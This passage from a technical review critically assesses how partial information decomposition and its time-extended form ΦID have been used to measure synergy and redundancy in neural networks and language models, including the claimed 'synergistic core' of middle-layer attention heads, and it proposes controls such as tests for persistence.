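Similarly, the removal experiments show that high-scoring neurons matter, but not that they matter because they combine information. Under MMI, the synergy of two neurons is the smaller of the amounts of information that each adds to the other. A neuron scores highly if it often adds information that its neighbours lack, and losing that information can do harm whether it is unique or synergistic. An inactive neuron scores zero, and removing it changes nothing. The networks in these experiments could have contained such neurons because they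 used rectified units, which output zero for any negative input and can stay inactive permanently.

The link between dropout and robustness has better support than the link between synergy and learning several tasks. Gutknecht and colleagues found a similar effect on vulnerability, which does not depend on the choice of PID definition. The link between synergy and learning several tasks has no such support yet, although Riedl and Rosas cite it as an established example.

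### The number of neurons needed together

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations based on Partial Information Decomposition*, used the full lattice instead of pairs. They applied the I_sx definition with a layer's neurons as the sources and the class label as the target. For each atom, they found the size of the smallest group of neurons that provides it. Representational complexity is the average of these sizes, weighted by the information in each atom. It fell from layer to layer and over training in networks with activations limited to a few levels, trained on MNIST and on small colour photographs.

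With two neurons, redundancy and unique information have size 1 and synergy has size 2, so complexity is 1 plus the fraction of the information that is synergistic. Under any non-negative PID, it is 2 for XOR and 1 when one neuron equals the label and the other is an irrelevant coin flip. Under I_sx it is 1.415 in both cases, because both have 0.415 bits of synergy out of 1 bit, even though the first system requires both neurons and the second only one. This makes the absolute values hard to interpret, but it doesn't invalidate a trend within a single network. The trend also fits the average degree of redundancy that Gutknecht and colleagues measured in a similar classifier, which rose over training and ended higher in the deeper layers.

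### Images and questions

Xiu and colleagues applied BROJA to 26 vision-language models from 11 open families, ranging from 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. The target was the model's own answer, whether right or wrong. Redundancy and the image's unique information were small everywhere, so the results mainly concern synergy and the text's unique information.

Synergy had a larger share on MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning, and POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not there. On Reefknot, another hallucination test, and PMC-VQA, which asks about medical images, synergy had a smaller share and text-only information had a larger one. The InternVL and Qwen families relied more on synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on the text. In LLaVA-1.5, synergy and text-only information both stayed low while training adjusted only the link between the image encoder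 and the language model. Both rose once training on visual instructions also adjusted the language model.

The table gives rank correlations across the 26 models. The co-information column has its sign reversed, so a positive value means accuracy rises as synergy increases relative to redundancy.

| Benchmark | Accuracy and synergy | Accuracy and text-only information | Accuracy and co-information, reversed | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
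|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.750 | 0.194 | 0.757 | 0.809 |
| POPE | 0.742 | −0.009 | 0.701 | 0.744 |
| Reefknot | 0.357 | 0.313 | 0.348 | 0.459 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.587 | 0.400 |

The choice of BROJA matters little for these results. Switching to another non-negative PID can lower synergy by at most BROJA's redundancy and raise it by at most the image's unique information under BROJA, and both quantities are small. I_dep would move some redundancy and synergy into the two unique parts, within these limits. The correlations with co-information cannot change, and on three benchmarks they are close to the correlations with synergy. On PMC-VQA the two correlations differ noticeably, so even a small redundancy affects how the models rank there, and another definition could change the correlation with synergy.

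A pointwise measure could change the picture much more. Suppose the answer is yes or no with equal probability, the text has one value for each answer, and the image is irrelevant but has K equally likely values. Every non-negative PID counts the whole bit as unique to the text. I_sx adds redundancy and synergy of

log2[2K/(K + 1)] bits each,

which is 0.415 bits for K = 2 and 0.986 bits for K = 100. When any particular image is rare, knowing "this image or this text" is almost the same as knowing the text. Under I_sx, a model that ignored detailed images could thus appear to have almost as much synergy as possible.

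Some of the estimated synergy follows from the format of the task. An image rarely reveals the answer by itself, because the question determines what to look for and, in multiple-choice tests, which letter goes with which option. Since the image's unique information is small, synergy nearly equals what the image adds once the text is known. The drop in accuracy when the image is removed reflects much the same thing, so its correlation with synergy confirms that the models use the image but is weaker evidence for a special process of fusion. Xiu and colleagues describe their results as associations.

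### Steps of reasoning

Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, use BROJA to find repetition in the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. The sources are the current step and all the earlier steps, and the target is the final answer. They turn each text into a vector, sort the vectors into discrete categories and estimate the atoms from these. A step counts as repetitive if the index

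R − η max{U, S}

is positive, where U is the unique information of the current step and η is a weight of at least 1.

On a dataset with labelled redundant steps, the index was over 10 percentage points more accurate than methods based on text similarity or information gain. Halder and colleagues also count the repetitive steps in each solution. On school mathematics problems, this count correlated with reasoning length at 0.91, 0.95 and 0.73 for three models. The correlation is partly automatic, because a longer solution has more steps that could count as repetitive. A more useful test was to fine-tune a smaller model on sets of solutions with different average counts. Fewer repetitive steps in the training data went with more efficient reasoning, as judged by another model (correlation −0.97).

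To see how much depends on BROJA, take η = 1. Substituting U = I(X;Y) − R and S = R − C, where X is the current step and Y the answer, turns the index into

min{2R − I(X;Y), C}.

A step is therefore repetitive if co-information is positive and more than half of the step's information is redundant. The first condition is the same under every definition, but the second is not. The earlier Gaussian sources, which have correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 with the target and 0.24 with each other, give an example if the weaker source is the current step.

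| Definition | Redundancy | Unique to current step | Synergy | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROJA | 0.126 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| I_dep | 0.043 | 0.083 | 0 | −0.040 |

BROJA classes the step as repetitive, but I_dep does not. With η = 1, every step that I_dep classes as repetitive is also repetitive under BROJA, but some steps are repetitive only under BROJA. If co-information is more than half of I(X;Y), the step is repetitive under every non-negative PID, so one could identify the clearest cases without choosing a particular PID.

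Halder and colleagues prove that a step which only repeats earlier content has no unique information or synergy. This holds under any non-negative PID, not only BROJA, because such a step adds nothing to the earlier ones and both atoms must therefore be zero. It can fail under a pointwise measure. In the earlier example of an unreliable copy, I_sx gives 0.557 bits of redundancy and 0.367 bits of synergy, although the copy adds nothing to the original. With η = 2, these values give an index of −0.177.

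Under any definition, a step that follows with certainty from earlier steps adds no Shannon information, even if it carries out a necessary calculation. In one of Halder and colleagues' examples, the first step is x/2, the second is 3/5 of that, and the answer is x/5. They attribute unique information to the second step because it involves a new computation. But if the fraction is the same in every problem, each step determines the other, and all their information is redundant. The index can separate useful calculation from repetition only if converting the text into categories loses some of what the earlier steps imply. Its success on labelled data is then partly due to that conversion.

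Their example of synergy, in which the steps 3x and 2y add up to the answer 3x + 2y, also depends on which values x and y can take. If x and y are independent fair bits, the answer is 0, 2, 3 or 5 and determines both, so this is the two-bit copy with new labels. Under BROJA, each step then has 1 bit of unique information and there is no synergy. Synergy can appear when x and y take a wider range of values, so that different pairs can have the same total.

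### Networks trained on information atoms

*A general framework for interpretable neural learning* (Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues, 2025) uses PID to train networks, whereas the studies above use it to describe networks already trained. Each neuron receives a receptive input, which carries the signal to process, and a contextual input, such as a label, which guides the processing. These two inputs are the sources, and the neuron's on-or-off output is the target. The neuron adjusts its connections to increase a weighted sum of the four PID atoms and H(Y|X1,X2), the randomness left in the output when both inputs are known.

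The weights on the atoms specify what the neuron should do. In supervised learning, for instance, the neuron should encode what the signal and the label have in common, so the natural goal is redundancy. Makkeh and colleagues chose I_sx because it is differentiable. Networks of these neurons learned supervised, unsupervised and associative-memory tasks. *Redundancy maximization as a principle of associative memory learning in Hopfield networks* (2026) develops the approach further for memory networks, using a neuron's recurrent input and its desired output as the sources.

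In these networks the definition is a design choice, and success shows that the resulting goal is useful for learning. It doesn't show that I_sx measures redundancy better than its rivals, because a goal only needs to push the connections in a helpful direction. One can work out how much the definition contributes. Let g_red, g_1, g_2 and g_syn be the weights on redundancy, the two unique atoms and synergy. Replacing the last three atoms with mutual informations and R leaves a single term that depends on the definition:

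(g_red + g_syn − g_1 − g_2) R.

If the weights in the bracket cancel, the goal contains only Shannon quantities, and training is the same under every PID. Co-information is such a goal, with weights of 1 on redundancy and −1 on synergy. Kay had earlier trained neurons on goals of this type. Training the same network once on redundancy and once on co-information would show what the decomposition adds. Repeating the redundancy run with another differentiable measure would show whether I_sx is essential.

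The names of the atoms can also be a poor guide to what a neuron will learn. With two independent, uniformly distributed binary inputs, a neuron that computes XOR and a neuron that copies one input both have 0.415 bits of I_sx synergy, so rewarding synergy alone would not favor XOR over copying. Rewarding synergy minus redundancy would, since the difference is 1 bit for XOR and 0 for copying, but this quantity is co-information with the sign reversed and can be computed without a PID.

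### "Synergy heads" without PID

Some researchers use "synergy" and "redundancy" for quantities that are not part of any PID. In *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026), Qin, Chen and colleagues sort the attention heads of models that process images and text into redundant, visual, language and synergy heads. They replace a head's output with noise and measure how much the direction of the layer's output changes. They call heads whose effect is far below average "causally redundant". For each remaining head, they replace the image, the text or both with noise and compare the head's outputs to estimate how much it depends on each.

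Qin and colleagues call a head redundant if replacing it barely changes the layer's output. In PID, a redundant source can carry a lot of information, as long as another source carries it too. Two heads with identical, strong outputs would be fully redundant under PID, but replacing either one would change the layer's output, so Qin and colleagues could classify neither as redundant.

Qin and colleagues classify a head as a synergy head if it depends on image and text in fairly typical proportions. Suppose a head adds two perpendicular vectors of equal length, one from the image and one from the text, and noise replaces either vector with an unrelated one of the same length. The method gives a total score of 0.5, with 0.25 for the image, 0.25 for the text and 0 for synergy. The head can still be classified as a synergy head, because the classification uses the balance between image and text,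 not the synergy score. They acknowledge that this score "is not the true synergy measure" and can be negative.

They found that the balance between image and text in these heads shifts when a model hallucinates, and that correcting the shift reduces hallucinations. This can be useful whatever the heads are called. But the scores compare the directions of vectors for particular inputs, whereas PID divides bits of information about a target across a distribution of inputs. The scores cannot be converted into PID quantities, so the result neither supports nor contradicts Xiu and colleagues' finding that synergy is associated with accuracy. Riedl and Rosas argue that many synergy-like measures are partial views of a single decomposition, but this cannot be assumed for a score defined without a target or a probability distribution.

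### The studies compared

| Study | Sources | Target | Definitions used | Estimation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and colleagues | Two hidden neurons, also larger groups | Digit label | I_min; BROJA and I_ccs without printed values | Counts of on-off states, corrected by shuffling | Redundancy leads early in training, unique information later |
| Proca and colleagues | Mostly two neurons in a layer | Whole next layer | MMI and I_min; MMI alone for recurrent networks | Bins or Gaussian copula | More synergy when two tasks use different inputs (p < 0.0001) |
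| Ehrlich and colleagues | Neurons of a layer | Class label | I_sx | Activations with few levels | Complexity falls through the layers and over training |
| Xiu and colleagues | Image and text | Model's answer | BROJA | Neural networks that approximate Q | Synergy and accuracy correlate at 0.36 to 0.75 |
| Halder and colleagues | Current and earlier reasoning steps | Final answer | BROJA | Text vectors sorted into categories | Over 10 points more accurate at finding redundant steps |
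| Makkeh and colleagues | Receptive and contextual input | Neuron's output | I_sx, as a training goal | Gradients of the atoms | Networks learn in three different settings |
| Qin and colleagues | Image and text | None | No PID | Cosine similarity after adding noise | Image–text balance shifts during hallucination |

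## The synergistic core reported in language models

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report that attention heads in the middle layers of several models interact mainly synergistically, while heads near the input and output interact mainly redundantly. They used the method that Luppi and colleagues had applied to the human brain, found an arrangement similar to the brain's, and suggest that synergistic processing is a fundamental property of intelligence.

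The experiments give good evidence that a model's middle heads matter. Whether those heads are synergistic depends on the measure, which extends PID from one target to two.

### Sixteen atoms

*Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) describes a framework, ΦID, for systems whose parts change over time. For two units with current values X1 and X2 and next values X1′ and X2′, the current values carry I(X1,X2;X1′,X2′) bits of information about the next values. An ordinary PID with X1 and X2 as sources and the pair (X1′,X2′) as target shows how this information is distributed across the current values, but not across the next values.

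ΦID therefore applies the four PID categories to both the current step and the next one, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 atoms. Un1→Un1 is storage, meaning information that only unit 1 holds now and only unit 1 holds at the next step. Un1→Un2 is transfer from unit 1 to unit 2. Red→Red is persistent redundancy, meaning information that both units hold now and at the next step. Syn→Syn is persistent synergy, meaning information that only the two units together provide, both now and at the next step.

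Mediano and colleagues illustrate persistent synergy with a pair of fair bits. At each step, a random pair with the same parity replaces the current one. Neither bit predicts anything by itself, and the pair predicts only the next parity. The system has 1 bit of Syn→Syn, and all its other atoms are zero.

Shannon's theory gives nine equations, one for each way of choosing unit 1, unit 2 or both in the present and in the future. A PID redundancy function gives six more, because the target can be either unit or both, and the sources can be the two present values or the two future values. These 15 equations are one too few to determine the 16 atoms. *Beyond integrated information* (2019) shows that a value for Red→Red is enough to determine the rest.

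In practice, researchers use a double-redundancy function, which measures the information that several groups of present values all provide about several groups of future values. Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2026), in *DIPHINE*, give the version based on MMI:

R(α→β) = min I(a;b),

where a runs over the groups in the present collection α and b over the groups in the future collection β. Möbius inversion then gives the atoms, as on the lattice of Williams and Beer. They point out that this version can produce negative atoms, although MMI never does so in an ordinary PID.

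### How the heads were ranked

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave each model 60 prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to writing an empathetic dialogue. The model generated 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per prompt. At every token they recorded the length, or norm, of each head's output vector, which gave 100 numbers per head for each prompt. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks (experts), they recorded the experts instead of the heads.

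They then calculated ΦID for every pair of heads and took Syn→Syn as the pair's synergy and Red→Red as its redundancy. For each head, they averaged these two values over prompts and over all pairs that include the head. They then ranked the heads by average synergy and by average redundancy, and subtracted the second rank from the first.

In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek families, this rank difference was highest in the middle layers. In Pythia-1B, which has published snapshots from throughout its training, the pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually, so it is learned and not a consequence of the architecture alone. The researchers also treated the pairwise values as connections in a network. The synergy network had higher global efficiency, meaning shorter paths between heads, and the redundancy network split more clearly into modules. Luppi and colleagues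 had found the same contrast in the brain.

A rank difference shows only how heads compare with one another. It averages to zero over the heads of any model, so some heads must rank as relatively synergistic even if redundancy exceeds synergy for every pair. Riedl and Rosas propose using this rank to test whether a reasoning model has less synergy per step than its base model. That test would need the values of the atoms themselves, because the average rank difference is zero in both models.

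The norm also discards the direction of a head's output, so two heads that write entirely different content with equal strength get the same value. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. They decompose information about how strongly two heads will write at the next token, not information about the text or the answer.

### I_min or MMI

The paper's methods give the formula for I_min as the redundancy function, while Riedl and Rosas say that the study used MMI. The appendix contains only the prompts and doesn't resolve the conflict, but other evidence favours MMI. Rosas is an author of both papers. The study computed the atoms with software by Mediano and colleagues, whose paper used double-redundancy functions based on I_ccs and MMI. A later study with the same public software lists MMI as its redundancy function but labels the MMI formula I_min. The settings in the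 original study's code would show which function it used.

For the problem described next, the answer makes only a difference of degree.

### Two units that ignore each other

Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let each unit keep its bit, so that X1′ = X1 and X2′ = X2. Neither unit affects the other, so one would expect 1 bit of storage in each and nothing else.

The next table gives the MMI double redundancy in bits. Rows are present collections and columns are future ones.

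| | Each unit separately | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The trouble starts in the top right corner. Each present bit provides 1 bit about the joint future, so the minimum is 1, although the two units provide different bits. The bottom left corner has the same problem with time reversed. This is the two-bit copy, once in each direction. Subtracting lower atoms from higher ones gives:

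| | →Red | →Un1 | →Un2 | →Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Un1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Un2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Syn | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The atoms add up to the correct total of 2 bits, and each unit has its expected bit of storage. But MMI also assigns 2 bits to persistent synergy, which four negative atoms offset. This is twice the persistent synergy it assigns to the parity system, which is actually synergistic, even though the two units here don't influence each other.

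For independent units like these, persistent synergy equals the redundancy of the two present values about the joint future, plus the redundancy of the two future values about the joint present, plus Red→Red. Under MMI, this sum is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 bits. Under BROJA, I_dep and I_ccs, the two-bit copy has no redundancy, so with Red→Red also at zero, persistent synergy is 0 and only the two bits of storage remain. This fits the intuition Liardi and colleagues describe for two unrelated time series.

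I_min gives the same 2 bits as MMI in this example. For independent Gaussian units that each carry 0.5 bits forward, MMI gives 1 bit of persistent synergy and I_min gives 0.54.

If two independent units carry different amounts of information forward, their persistent synergy under MMI is twice the smaller amount. In a model made entirely of independent heads, averaging this synergy over pairs would therefore rank the heads by how well each one's norm predicts its own next value, apart from ties. Every head's persistent redundancy would be zero, so the final rank difference would put the heads in the same order.

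### Heads that move together

Real heads process the same text, so their norms are usually correlated. Suppose that each unit follows X′ = φX + noise, where φ is the correlation between its successive values. The noise is Gaussian and correlated across the units, which gives them a constant correlation c, but neither unit influences the other. Let

a = −½ log2(1 − φ²)

be the information a unit carries about its own next value, and let

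b = −½ log2(1 − φ²c²)

be the information it carries about the other unit's next value. Under MMI, persistent synergy is 2a − b and persistent redundancy is b.

| φ | c | Persistent synergy | Persistent redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.415 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.252 | 0.163 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.396 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.626 | 0.770 |

When units are correlated, steadier ones have more persistent synergy and more persistent redundancy. Higher correlation between the units lowers the synergy and raises the redundancy. A steady head may therefore rank high on both lists, so subtracting ranks can cancel some of the effect of steadiness. The heads that rank highest after subtraction are then those whose norms are steady but vary separately from the norms of other heads. Under a definition that gives independent units no redundancy, much of the information in these heads would count as unique.

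The middle-layer pattern could thus mean that each middle head's activity is steady and independent of the others, while heads in the outer layers rise and fall together. That would be an interesting finding about specialisation rather than synergy. Such specialisation could also emerge during training. It could even partly explain the contrast between the two networks, because a synergy matrix that depends only on the steadiness of individual heads has no separate modules.

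The heads may well have real joint dynamics on top of their individual persistence, so none of this shows that the core is an artefact. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues' MMI analysis of heartbeat and breathing data leaves a similar ambiguity. The largest atoms were the storage in each signal and persistent synergy. Two signals that mostly persist separately would produce those same large atoms, but so could two that interact.

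### Why the difference depends on the definition

With two sources and one target, changing the definition shifts synergy and redundancy by the same amount, so their difference stays the same. However, Syn→Syn minus Red→Red can change with the definition.

The ΦID equations show that it does not. They give

(Syn→Syn) − (Red→Red) = K + F + B,

where K is a combination of the nine mutual informations. F is the redundancy of the two present values about the joint future, minus their redundancy about each future value separately. B is the same quantity with present and future exchanged. Red→Red itself cancels, but the six PID redundancies remain in F and B. For the two independent bits, K is 0, and F + B is 2 under MMI and 0 under BROJA. Redundancy about a joint target cannot simply be replaced by redundancy about its parts, and the conflict between the target chain rule and non-negative atoms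 arises with just such targets.

Ranking adds another dependence on the definition, which would be present even in an ordinary PID. Suppose that three heads have these average values:

| Head | Synergy | Redundancy | Synergy minus redundancy | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |

If another definition adds 0.5 bits to both of head A's values, the differences in bits stay the same. But A now ranks first on both values, C second and B last, so all three rank differences become zero.

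Studies with real data can also disagree about ΦID atoms. Mediano and colleagues and Galeano Muñoz and colleagues both decomposed the transfer entropy between heart and breathing signals from the Fantasia database. Transfer entropy is the information that one signal's present adds about the other's future. Mediano and colleagues used I_ccs and found that Syn→Un dominated the transfer from breathing to heart, while Galeano Muñoz and colleagues used MMI and found that Syn→Red dominated in both directions. The studies also used different estimation methods, and Mediano and colleagues report that their results hold under MMI, so the choice of definition may not explain the disagreement.

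### Controls for persistence

The most direct control would keep each head's series intact but break the link between heads. To do this, one could shift one head's series by a random number of tokens, wrapping the end around to the beginning, and recalculate the atoms. If the middle layers still had the most persistent synergy, the persistence of individual heads would explain much of the pattern. Shuffling single tokens would be a poor control because it would also destroy that persistence. For this kind of analysis, Riedl and Rosas recommend shuffling whole blocks and checking for autocorrelation, the tendency of a series to resemble its own recent past.

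A simpler check would be to rank each head by the correlation between its successive norms, and by its average correlation with other heads. If these two numbers reproduced the layer pattern and predicted the damage from removing heads, ΦID would have added little.

One could also calculate whole-minus-sum integrated information, which needs no redundancy function. It is the information the pair carries about its joint future, minus the information each unit carries about its own future. It is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 for the two independent bits, 2a − 2a = 0 for every row of the Gaussian table, and 1 bit for the parity system. It includes transfer between units and subtracts Red→Red, so it is not a pure measure of synergy, and Mediano and colleagues show that it can be negative in highly redundant systems. A clearly positive value in the middle layers would still be evidence of joint dynamics that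 the units' separate persistence cannot explain.

In their reporting guidelines, Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to repeat an analysis with a second measure that could disagree with the first. They also recommend testing the analysis on systems with known atoms, including one in which the information is unique, because MMI and BROJA give different results for that system. For ΦID, the equivalent test system is the pair of independent units.

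Estimation error is another reason for caution. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues prove that, under MMI, the error in Syn→Syn comes from errors in four or six of the nine mutual informations, while the error in Red→Red comes from only one. In their simplest simulations, the average error was about 0.001 for Red→Red and between 0.018 and 0.036 for Syn→Syn, even though they trained their estimator on 100,000 time points. The series from the language models have only 100 points each. Averaging over many pairs and prompts reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the pairs share.

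### What the interventions show

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also switched off heads one after another, starting with those that had the highest rank difference, and compared the result with switching heads off in five random orders. They measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. Both versions processed the same text, generated by the intact model, so early differences could not accumulate. In all four models they tested, removing the high-ranked heads changed the predictions more than removing heads at random.

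They also added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter and least when it was in the most redundant quarter.

The last experiment trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. This half was the most synergistic, the most redundant or a random selection, with five runs for each. Under reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and receives rewards, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy, about 1.4 standard deviations above random heads and 5.0 above redundant heads. Under supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, the three selections did not differ significantly.

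Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the contrast arises because reinforcement learning promotes generalisation, which needs synergy, while supervised training promotes memorisation. But the contrast may have other causes, since the two methods also used different training data and the experiment covered only one small model.

The interventions establish that the ranking predicts which heads cause the most damage when disturbed and which are the most useful to train. Riedl and Rosas also describe the synergistic core as causally necessary for capabilities that require integration. This does not follow from the interventions, because losing unique information also does harm, as it did when Proca and colleagues removed neurons. MMI ranks two independent units as highly synergistic, and removing either one loses a bit that the other cannot supply.

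The position of the heads is another possible explanation. High-ranked heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so comparing synergistic with redundant heads largely compares middle layers with outer ones. Choosing high-ranked and low-ranked heads within the same layers would separate the two explanations.

A more specific test would remove heads one at a time and in pairs. If two heads encoded an answer jointly, as in XOR, removing either one would do as much damage as removing both. If they contributed separately, the damage from removing both would be roughly the sum of the damage from removing each. If they were redundant, removing one would do little damage unless the other was also removed. Removing large groups in order of rank cannot distinguish these cases. Even the pairwise test would measure synergy about the model's output, whereas the ranking measures synergy about the heads'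 next norms.

### The same two atoms in a study of reasoning

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied nearly the same method to models that solve school mathematics problems. They recorded head norms while Qwen3-8B-Base answered ten questions from the GSM8K dataset. For every pair of heads, they calculated Syn→Syn, which they call composition, and Red→Red, which they call preservation. They subtracted the values directly instead of their ranks.

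High-scoring heads were again concentrated in the middle layers, though the exact location varied and the region began earlier in the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base. When Zhang and colleagues used the multilayer perceptrons, the other main component of each layer, the change across layers was more gradual. In Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy fell most when they removed the highest-scoring heads first, less when they removed heads in random order, and least when they removed the lowest-scoring heads first. They left the first and last layers out of this test. This excludes the most extreme differences in position, but smaller ones remain.

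The study extends the finding to other models and tasks, but it doesn't test the definition. Both studies use head norms, the same two atoms, the same public software and probably the same redundancy function. Zhang and colleagues standardise each series so that the scores reflect temporal patterns rather than overall size. This doesn't affect the problem of persistence, because rescaling a variable doesn't change its mutual information with other variables. Subtracting values may make the problem worse than subtracting ranks does. In the Gaussian example, the difference is 2a − 2b, which grows with φ for any fixed correlation below 1. At a correlation of 0.9, it rises from 0.09 bits for φ = 0.5 to 0.86 bits for φ = 0.9.

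Their strongest evidence about the middle layers comes from an experiment that does not use ΦID. They built word sequences that follow the same abstract rule, such as ABBA, from two vocabularies with no words in common. In the middle layers, the internal vectors for the two vocabularies were more alike, and a classifier trained to recognise the rule in one vocabulary worked better on the other. Individual words became harder to identify from the vectors at about the same depth. These results support the view that middle layers represent abstract relations, but they do not show whether pairs of heads do this synergistically or through separate contributions.

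### Triples of heads in the first layer

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) reports redundancy among triples of heads, which at first seems to fit a redundant periphery. The method treats heads as players in a cooperative game and assigns each group a value based on the joint entropy of its outputs. A pair's extra value, beyond that of its two members, is their mutual information. A triple's extra value is positive for synergy and negative for redundancy.

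Bouchaffra reduced each head's output to the positions that received the most attention and estimated the entropies from 500 GSM8K examples. For GPT-2 and BERT, the analysis of pairs and triples covered only the first layer. Every triple had a negative value, including those in a third model, TinyLlama.

The sample size could explain this result. With 500 examples, an estimated entropy can't exceed the natural logarithm of 500, which is 6.215, the same value Bouchaffra reports for almost every pair of heads in BERT. If each head gives a different output for every example, each single entropy and each joint entropy is estimated at 6.215. The estimated mutual information is then also 6.215 (6.215 + 6.215 − 6.215), even if the heads are unrelated.

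The GPT-2 example looks similar. The triple of heads 0, 1 and 2 has a value of −5.403, and head 1 has a lower entropy than the other two. If the entropies of the other two heads and all the joint entropies were at the ceiling, the triple's value would be exactly minus the entropy of head 1. The lowest pairwise mutual information in that layer is about 5.4, which fits this explanation. Shuffling the examples separately for each head would show how much apparent redundancy remains when there is no real redundancy.

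Even without this problem, the study would not confirm the synergistic core. It has no target and no time step, so its redundancy means only that heads vary together across examples. It also has no triples from deeper layers of GPT-2 and BERT for comparison.

Bouchaffra also scores each head by its entropy plus half the information it shares with each of the other heads in its layer. In TinyLlama, the highest scores are again in the middle, in layers 8 to 16 of 22. In GPT-2, removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. At removal rates up to about 12%, random removal sometimes raised perplexity less. The score rises when a head shares more information with others, and such sharing is closer to redundancy than to synergy. A ranking can therefore help predict which heads a model needs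 without measuring synergy.
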